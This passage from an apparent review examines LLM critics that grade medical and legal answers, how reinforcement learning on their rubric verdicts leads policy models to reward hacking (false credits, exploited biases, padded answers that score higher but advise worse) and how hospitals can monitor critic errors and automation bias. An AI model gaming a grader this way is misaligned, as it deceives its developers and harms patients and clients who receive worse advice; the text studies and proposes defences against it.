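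In a study of 205 student scripts from four American law exams, comparing answers in pairs did not have the same advantage. Critics given the professor's rubric agreed with the professor's grades no better when they compared scripts in pairs than when they scored each script separately. The scripts were real answers with uneven strengths, so they are probably a better guide to ordinary legal work, although only one professor graded each exam.

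### The right law on the right date

Unlike most medical facts, a legal answer can be right in one country and wrong in another. Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that general ability does not make up for not knowing local law. On their Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 earned 64 percent of the available points for reasoning but only 38 percent for legal accuracy, while Qwen3-Max earned 77 and 68 percent. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, and the critic was also a Qwen model, which may have affected the scores. But a model that gets local law wrong in its own answers is unlikely to catch the same mistakes in another model's without help.

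Whether a legal answer is correct also depends on the date. *Beyond Case Law* describes a 2022 reform that split South Korea's fire-safety code into two new codes. Search engines often still ranked the old code first because so many people had clicked on it, and models trained on older text often gave obsolete standards. A critic could also apply the old code if it learned that code in training, retrieved it, or relied on a reference answer from before the reform.

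Even current law may be spread over several documents. One Korean question concerned the "windowless floor" classification, which can require a building's owner to install sprinklers. A floor counts as windowless if its usable openings total no more than one thirtieth of the floor area. The fire-safety decree states this rule but refers to a building decree for how to measure floor area. A critic given only the fire-safety decree can check the fraction but can't tell whether an answer measured the area correctly.

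The paper gave models questions that required two linked documents, withheld the second, and offered the option of saying that the information was insufficient. GPT-4o chose this option 72 percent of the time. Four models from the Qwen, Exaone and HyperClova families did so only 43 to 54 percent of the time and otherwise picked an answer. Further training on legal text made two Qwen models better at answering with complete information but worse at recognising when something was missing.

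The result suggests a useful test for critics, though these models were not acting in that role. A developer can remove the decisive provision from a critic's material and check whether it reports that it can't judge the answer. Critics tuned on legal text need this test too, since the tuning may have made them more confident but no more careful.

### From exams to advice for clients

An exam question contains the relevant facts and usually makes clear which country's law applies, but clients often leave out important facts, sometimes because they don't know those facts matter. Suppose a tenant asks how to get her deposit back and doesn't mention that she signed a settlement with the landlord last month. An answer can state the law on deposits correctly and still be bad advice if it doesn't include a question about whether she has signed anything. People who write exam rubrics have little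 reason to give credit for that question.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to this situation, because 473 of its 649 questions are legal consultations, mostly based on real users' queries. Answers can earn points for asking about missing facts or warning of an urgent deadline. Most of the stronger models scored lower on consultations than on exam questions. Kimi K2.6, for example, earned 73 percent of the points on consultations and 82 percent on exams. But the paper doesn't report the critic's agreement with experts separately for the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from it whether consultations are also harder to judge.

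The overall agreement of 79 percent is also a poor measure of how well a critic judges dangerous advice. Only 500 of the 12,337 criteria, or about 4 percent, concern ethics and safety, which includes unlawful, misleading or overconfident advice. A critic could misjudge most of these and still agree with experts on 79 percent of all criteria. Chen and colleagues warn that a high score on their benchmark does not show that a model is safe to use unsupervised in important legal decisions. Nagl and colleagues state that they have not validated their critic for legal practice.

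The Korean fire-safety questions came from a public petition website, so they resemble what clients ask. The critic did fairly well on them because officials had already answered each one. A new client's question has no official answer yet, so the good results apply mainly to testing a legal assistant on questions that lawyers have answered in advance, and to standard questions that come up often enough to justify a rubric. None of these studies measures how many harmful errors a critic would catch in live advice to clients.

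## Training a model on the critic's verdicts

A critic that ranks two legal assistants correctly can still do harm when a developer trains one of them on its verdicts. Many of the critic's errors cancel out in a ranking, because nobody has adapted the answers to its weaknesses. Training shifts the assistant towards whatever the critic scores well, so if the critic wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, that kind will tend to become more common.

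Suppose a critic checks whether answers about chest pain tell the patient to call emergency services now. It is nearly always right, but it also accepts the sentence "chest pain can be an emergency". If 10 of 1,000 answers from the untrained model use that sentence instead of the advice, the critic loses one percentage point of accuracy, and a test against doctors would hardly reveal the problem. Training then makes the sentence more common, because it earns the points and fits any patient. If half of the trained model's answers use it instead of the advice, the unchanged critic misjudges half of the answers. The recall that doctors measured before training may therefore be far higher than the critic's recall on the trained model's answers.

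### How verdicts become rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They turn a critic's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for faults avoided) / (total points, ignoring minus signs)

A rubric might have positive criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a penalty of 4 for a serious fault. An answer that misses only the 3-point criterion and avoids the fault gets a reward of (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 0.79. If the critic wrongly credits the missing criterion, the reward rises to 1, the same as for a perfect answer. Even an empty answer gets 4/14, or 0.29, because it avoids the fault.

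Most of the experiments below train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose one of four answers is perfect and the other three miss the 3-point criterion. The average is 0.84, so training discourages the three incomplete answers. If the critic wrongly credits one of them with meeting the criterion, that answer scores 1 and the average rises to 0.89. Training then encourages it as strongly as the perfect answer. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that a single false credit can thus reverse the direction of training.

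### Gains on medical questions

Rubric rewards can still improve medical answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write rubrics from reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini was the critic, and the model being trained was the small Qwen2.5-7B. The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on the critic's overall ratings without a rubric.

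In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the critic had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

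Model-written rubrics worked as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer, and noticeably worse when it did not. This suggests that models can draft decent rubrics if an expert document supplies the content.

The main comparison has a weakness, however, because the critic, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the final test. If the policy model had learned to exploit the critic's errors, doing so would have raised its test score without improving its answers.

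Question-specific rubrics are also expensive when experts write them. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by condensing physicians' criteria from one part of HealthBench into 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing clinical information. For each conversation, a model selects the relevant criteria, 11 or 12 on average. Qwen3-8B trained with this method scored 0.345 on the physicians' original criteria, compared with 0.321 when trained with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question and 0.278 when trained with a single general instruction. Applying all 29 criteria to every conversation instead gave a score of only 0.051.

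After training, the model's answers averaged 364 tokens, or word pieces, down from 683. One of the 29 criteria forbids long or redundant answers, which may explain the drop. Yang and colleagues caution that short answers can still contain other shortcuts, such as stock phrases.

Some of the gain may come from prompting rather than from the critic's verdicts, because the researchers also put the selected criteria in the policy model's prompt during training. Giving GPT-5 the criteria without any training raised its score for awareness of context from 0.23 to 0.50. A hospital could try prompting first, since a prompt is much easier to reverse than a training run.

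### Training on a weak critic

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two critics, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which is substantially more expensive to run, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same rubrics but never contributed to the reward. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 percent.

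Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the critic now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected:

| Training critic | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

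By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new medical credit that GPT-4o-mini gave the model was false by the panel's standard. That share could rise even if the number of false credits stayed constant, because genuine improvements become rarer during training. But the total scores also diverged. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, while the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Policy models with two and four times as many parameters showed the same pattern of false credits.

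HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided a separate check. The score of the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as 25 percent. The model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training on the weak critic's verdicts still improved the model on this test, but a developer who watched only the training reward would have continued long after step 200.

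The researchers used models to classify 53,447 false credits from all the runs. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion. For instance, if a criterion requires both a warning about bleeding and advice to ask the prescriber, the critic might accept the warning alone. In 35 percent, the critic credited something the answer never stated, as when it infers "call emergency services" from a description of heart attacks. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related statement in place of the required one, such as a remark that painkillers can interact with other medicines when the criterion required a warning about ibuprofen and warfarin.

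GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A stronger critic therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Rubric writers can prevent some of the partial credits by putting only one requirement in each criterion, as Chen and colleagues do.

### Planted biases and deleted advice

Real critics have many weaknesses, so it is hard to tell which one a policy model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by giving a critic a known bias. They added 0.5 to the critic's ordinary score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each of four such biases.

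On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, training instead lowered the score to 36.1. Bonuses for particular words and for phrases of blessing removed most of the benefit of training, leaving scores of 44.4 and 43.2. A bonus for a particular format had no such effect on the medical questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced that format by chance. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most real biases, so these runs show that a bias can cause this damage but not how much damage to expect.

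The model began to exploit the biases between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. It tended to start sooner if the feature the critic favoured often appeared in good answers. A short pilot run may therefore show no problem only because it ended before the exploitation began.

Fan and Yoon tested whether critics check for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a critic had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent. When the researchers deleted general remarks instead, the critics gave credit in 93 and 95 percent of cases. The required content evidently affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have. The exact figures are uncertain because some original credits may already have been false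 and a model made the deletions.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A more accurate critic does not make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts with the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they judged without them.

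Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90 percent of the points went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. Criteria that required correctness or forbade something carried 9 percent. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose. The share of claims that were false did not clearly rise with the rubric score, so the main problem may be that longer answers make more claims, including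 false ones.

None of these training experiments used legal questions, but the same could easily happen in law. Many criteria for grading legal answers reward raising an issue, so a model could learn to list every conceivable claim against a landlord and not mention until the fourth page that the deadline is Friday.

The comparison has limits. The prompt for judging without a rubric still included instructions to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it partly determined the result. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and its safety rating did not fall.

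The reference panel also consists of models, and no doctor compared the trained and untrained answers. In a separate test on about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, the unanimous panel reached a macro F1 of 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3, so GPT-4o-mini was only about four points worse than the panel. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been sound, and GPT-OSS-120B may agree with the panel partly because they share errors. The researchers also trained each combination of critic and subject only once. The exploitation is probably real, given the decline on HealthBench, but the exact shares of false credit depend on the panel.

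### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the conflict between rubric scores and answer quality, but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria, which lets easy points outweigh the most important advice. One trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

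The study tested this explanation by keeping the criteria and changing only how they combine. It measured the rubric score on HealthBench and a second score, called appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria that training had not used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Reward in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
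| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In a grouped rubric, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. A group can also have a failure clause, a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose the 5-point and 3-point criteria from the earlier example form one group, and the 2-point criterion and the penalty form another. An answer that misses the 3-point criterion loses all 8 points of its group and earns 6/14, or 0.43, instead of 0.79. Grouping also makes the critic's mistakes more serious, because wrongly crediting the missing criterion raises the reward to 1 from 0.43 rather than from 0.79.

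Grouping with the original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. That is good evidence that summing points contributes to the loss, but the model still ended far below its starting point. Points for different groups still add up, so a model can gain by adding material. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, may account for some of the remaining loss.

Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not help on its own, as appropriateness was only 27.1. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model restored appropriateness only by preventing the model from learning much. A model trained to copy a set of released example answers did far better, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness and matching the best rubric score, though it lost nearly 6 points on medical exam questions. This fits Sharma and colleagues' results, so a developer who has good example answers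 should first try training a model to copy them.

The study also describes a test that requires no training, in which the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a rubric item without explaining it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A hospital that saw such figures would know, before paying for a training run, that the reward needed repair.

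### Better checks and several critics

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the critic gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. The method also revises unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails.

On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary rubric training and 13.0 with the new method. But a variant of GRPO without these changes reached 13.3. With Qwen3-8B, the new method scored higher, 10.3 to 9.7. The researchers trained each version only once, so such small differences could be due to chance. Removing the extra evidence checks lowered the smaller model's score by 1.2 points. A new model trained on the final rubric alone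 scored only 9.0, which suggests that the rubric has to change along with the model's mistakes.

A developer can also train a model on several critics at once. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, first trained the same policy model with each of five critics separately, using the same medical rubrics. The HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 without training. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, lower than with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

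Ignoring the answers on which the two critics strongly disagreed, only about 5 percent of the total, raised the result to 0.347. The method replaces the reward for each of these answers with the average reward of the others in its group, so the answer has no influence on training. The best result, 0.364, came from also giving each critic more weight when it was more confident. That version used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as critics, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the extra gain may reflect its own preferences. As with any panel, the method doesn't remove errors that both critics make.

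Liu and colleagues found that penalizing length cut the average answer from about 3,900 to 1,800 characters without lowering the HealthBench score. The penalty is worth using because patients have to read the answers, but the results on appropriateness suggest that it will not restore missing advice by itself.

### When to stop training

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can keep rising after the answers have begun to deteriorate. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at or just before the end. Developers should save the model at regular intervals and score each version on a fixed set of new questions, using critics that were not used in training. If that score has not risen over several checks, they should stop training and return to the best saved version.

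Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside critic. They give the policy model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model writes much the same without the rubric as with it. Across the main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two always peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak critic, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its highest value, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below when stopping at the highest training reward.

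However, this signal cannot reveal a bad rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as critic, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the models that judged without rubrics chose the untrained model's answers. A developer therefore also needs to compare answers without the rubric during training, and doctors or lawyers should make some of those comparisons.

### What experts should read before release

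Before release, doctors should compare pairs of answers from the old and new models, without knowing which model wrote which and without seeing the rubric. They should say which answer they would rather send to the patient and whether either is unsafe. If they prefer the new model in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the preference rate is about 50 to 69 percent, so a release decision may need more pairs. They should judge safety separately, because clearer style in 60 answers does not make up for missing a heart attack in one.

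Urgent cases are rare in a random sample, so the doctors also need a separate set of them. For each case, they should note whether the answer gives the essential advice and how far into the answer it first appears. Lawyers can do the same for cases with a short deadline.

The doctors should also read some of the new model's highest-scoring answers, since false credits raise scores. They should then check a random sample of criteria that the critic credited to the new model but not to the old one. For each criterion, they should mark the sentence that meets it. If no sentence does, the credit is false. If one does, a developer can delete it and run the critic again, as Fan and Yoon did. If the critic still credits "tells the patient to call emergency services now" after that advice has been deleted, it should not supply the reward for another round of training.

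## Catching critic errors once the system is in use

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks a hospital's assistant about back pain, and the reply recommends ibuprofen without mentioning the risk of bleeding. The critic passes the reply, and no doctor reads it, because the doctors only read what the critic flags. Three weeks later, another hospital treats the patient for a bleeding ulcer. Its staff record that he took both drugs but don't ask why he took ibuprofen, so the first hospital never learns of the mistake.

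Legal errors can stay hidden even longer. A tenant whose assistant gave her the wrong deadline may discover the mistake a year later, when the landlord's lawyer objects, or she may assume that she had a weak case.

Court decisions show how errors can build up when nobody complains. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, which the creditor wins because the defendant did not respond. In 4 percent, it found defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, but the court had rejected none on the grounds that the audit covered. The court's reviewers were people with about four minutes per case, but a model critic's misses would be just as hard to notice, because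 they too would end up among the approved cases.

A hospital's routine figures can improve even as its critic gets worse. Critic A from the earlier example flags 180 of the 200 dangerous replies among 10,000. If an update cut its recall from 90 to 50 percent, the doctors who read the flags would see 100 dangerous replies instead of 180 and might conclude the assistant had become safer.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Of the 49 medical studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, only one had put a critic into production.

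### Which replies people should read

Critic A passes 9,330 of the 10,000 replies, including 20 dangerous ones. If a doctor needs five minutes per reply, the main options compare as follows:

| What doctors read | Replies read | Hours | Missed dangers they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 10,000 | 833 | All 20 |
| Flagged replies | 670 | 56 | None |
| Flagged replies and those on which a second critic disagrees | More than 670 | More than 56 | Only those that the second critic flags |
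| Flagged replies and a random sample of 470 passed ones | 1,140 | 95 | About 1 |

Having people read every output loses most of the savings from using a critic. It still makes sense where a professional has to read the text anyway, as with a discharge letter that a doctor signs, and the critic then provides a second check.

Reviewers who read only the replies a critic flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. This works especially badly for omissions, since critics in one study did hardly better than chance at ranking incomplete answers.

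A second critic helps only with errors that it doesn't share with the first, and even critics from different companies share many.

A hospital could also send doctors the replies the critic is unsure about. This helps with borderline cases, but models are often confident when they are wrong. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked chatbots to decide 60 contract-law cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7 percent of cases, Perplexity in 15 percent and ChatGPT in 6.7 percent. These chatbots were answering legal questions, not judging answers, but a critic that was equally confident in its mistakes would not send them for review.

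Therefore, only full review or random sampling can reveal an error that every critic confidently misses. Sampling leaves most of these misses undiscovered, but it is meant to show how common they are and what kind of mistake causes them.

### How many passed replies to check

If doctors check 300 randomly chosen replies that the critic passed and find no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of all passed replies are faulty. If a share p were faulty, the probability of finding no faults would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of replies checked gives roughly the same upper limit, as long as none of them was faulty.

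A rate just below 1 percent can still mean low recall. One percent of 9,330 replies is 93, and if critic A had flagged 180 dangerous replies and missed 93, its recall would be 180 / 273, or 66 percent. A clean sample of 300 can't rule this out.

Critic A actually misses 20 replies, or about one in 470 of those it passes. A doctor would have to read about 470 passed replies, which takes 39 hours, to find one miss on average. Even then, she would have a 36 percent chance of finding none. She would have to read about 1,300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

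She can save time by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely or especially harmful. If 2,000 of the passed replies concern medicines and contain 15 of the 20 misses, she can expect to find about one miss in every 133 of them she reads. She should still sample some of the other replies, because the hospital may be wrong about where the dangers are. To estimate the overall rate, she has to weight each group's result by the number of replies in the group.

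As in the original test, the doctors should judge the sample without knowing the critic's verdicts, for example by reading passed and flagged replies mixed together.

Finding one error the critic missed can lead to many others. If a doctor finds the reply about ibuprofen, the hospital can search for every reply the critic passed that mentions either drug, contact the patients and correct the rubric. It can do this only if it has kept the replies together with the critic's verdicts, the sources the critic used, and the versions of the model and rubric.

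### Planted cases and retesting

Organisers of high-stakes exams mix in scripts with known scores to catch graders who have become stricter or more lenient, as Nagl describes. A hospital can do the same with its critic. Suppose the hospital adds 20 replies with known dangers each week and blocks them from reaching patients. A critic with a recall of 90 percent should flag about 18 of them. It would flag 14 or fewer by chance only about once in 90 weeks, so that result is a good reason to investigate.

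Planted cases can also test the doctors. If a doctor approves a planted reply that omits the bleeding risk, the hospital learns that human review has the same gap as the critic. The hospital should keep writing new cases, because staff may come to recognise the old ones. Planted cases only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

A hospital should also retest the critic on a fixed set of expert-labelled replies whenever the critic, the policy model, the rubric or a relevant guideline changes. It should compare the results case by case, because a new weakness may not show in the overall figure. For example, the old and new versions of a critic might each catch 45 of 50 dangerous replies, but the new one might miss all five that concern children.

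A new guideline can also make the expert labels wrong. If it lowers the maximum dose of a drug, doctors have to relabel every reply that mentions the old dose before the critic is retested. Otherwise, a critic will score well for enforcing outdated advice. If an outside company runs the critic, the hospital should insist on a fixed model version, or the critic may change without the hospital knowing it needs a retest.

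### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Full review works only if the doctor notices what the critic missed, but she may trust the critic's approval and read less carefully. This tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically is called automation bias. Most experiments have tested how doctors respond to a model's wrong diagnosis, not to a critic's wrong approval, so they are only indirect evidence.

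*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

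Physicians who were offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those offered the flawed set. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed set. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The training did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

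The way a model presents its answer also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis this often:

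| What the radiologists saw | Share who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% |

Some of them may have reached the wrong diagnosis independently. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the table gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help physicians catch errors. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from GPT-4, which was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing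 physicians the model's reasoning also did not undo the effect of its biased answers.

Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. The accuracy of their own answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

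In 48 cases, a physician started with the correct answer and the model then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35 percent) when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the sources at random, the questions with convincing sources may also have been the harder ones. Still, the result suggests a risk in designing critics to quote evidence for their verdicts. A quotation lets a doctor check the verdict, but if she misreads it, she may drop a sound objection.

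A critic that seldom errs does less damage overall, but its low error rate doesn't mean that readers will catch the errors it does make. The same is true of the model in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), whose wrong predictions misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists were misled in one in ten of the cases where they could have been.

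Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

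The order of work seems to matter too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. A hospital could therefore have doctors record their own verdict on a reply before it shows them the critic's. This takes longer, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians still gave up correct answers even though they had answered first.

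### Whether lawyers notice wrong advice

The closest legal experiment tested a system that works much like a critic. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check debt collection files against seven legal requirements, mark each as satisfied or not, and quote the relevant passages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without these verdicts. Students with the verdicts judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and spent about a quarter less time on each.

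The students caught most of the system's mistakes but followed some that unaided students avoided. Of 11 case reviews that should have been rejected for a serious defect, students rejected 8 without the system and 9 with it. They found 3 of 6 gaps in the chain of ownership of a debt, with or without it. Worledge and colleagues saw the clearest gains where students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, which a quoted passage makes quick to confirm. There were too few defects to establish how many a court would catch, and court staff have more experience than the students but less time per case.

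Accepting a model's suggested changes also risks making good work worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, all of whom used AI to revise a legal memo in the last phase. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

Lawyers may also catch the most obvious errors but miss subtler ones. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) considered misleading summaries and interpretations harder to detect than citation errors. One described research tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not support, an error that lawyers will miss if they only check that a case exists.

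*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that there is no adequate evidence of how severe legal AI's errors are or how likely lawyers are to catch them. A public database lists more than 2,293 incidents involving hallucinated legal material, but it can only include errors that somebody noticed.

### Critics that help the reader

A critic can also help a professional find errors by pointing to possible faults instead of approving the whole answer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what the critic should find.

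CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and reviewers who worked with it caught more than those who worked alone. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did by itself, presumably because they rejected some of its false reports. The result does not transfer directly to medicine, because a programmer can often run code to see whether a reported bug is real, but a doctor has no such test for a reported drug interaction.

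A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar idea on doctors. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three models from different families rated the recommendation on average. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

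This is the best evidence so far that critics can help physicians resist wrong advice. However, the physicians received both kinds of information, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the critics. The average score also doesn't show what happens when the critics are wrong. A green light on a dangerous recommendation might make a doctor less careful than no light would.

Critics can also catch errors that experts overlook. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o flagged an answer for including drugs that are not for asthma, an error that human reviewers had missed. So even a hospital that has the resources for full review may benefit from a critic, provided that its doctors also look for problems the critic didn't raise.

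### Laws that require human review

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

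Adding a person at the end of the process does not always avoid Article 22. In a 2023 ruling on a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party's decision draws strongly on it. Nagl concludes that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks making a solely automated decision, and considers it unsettled how much review is enough. The same reasoning could apply to a legal aid office that rejects applicants whenever a critic scores their cases as weak. A critic that only checks the wording of a general information leaflet probably makes no decision about a person.

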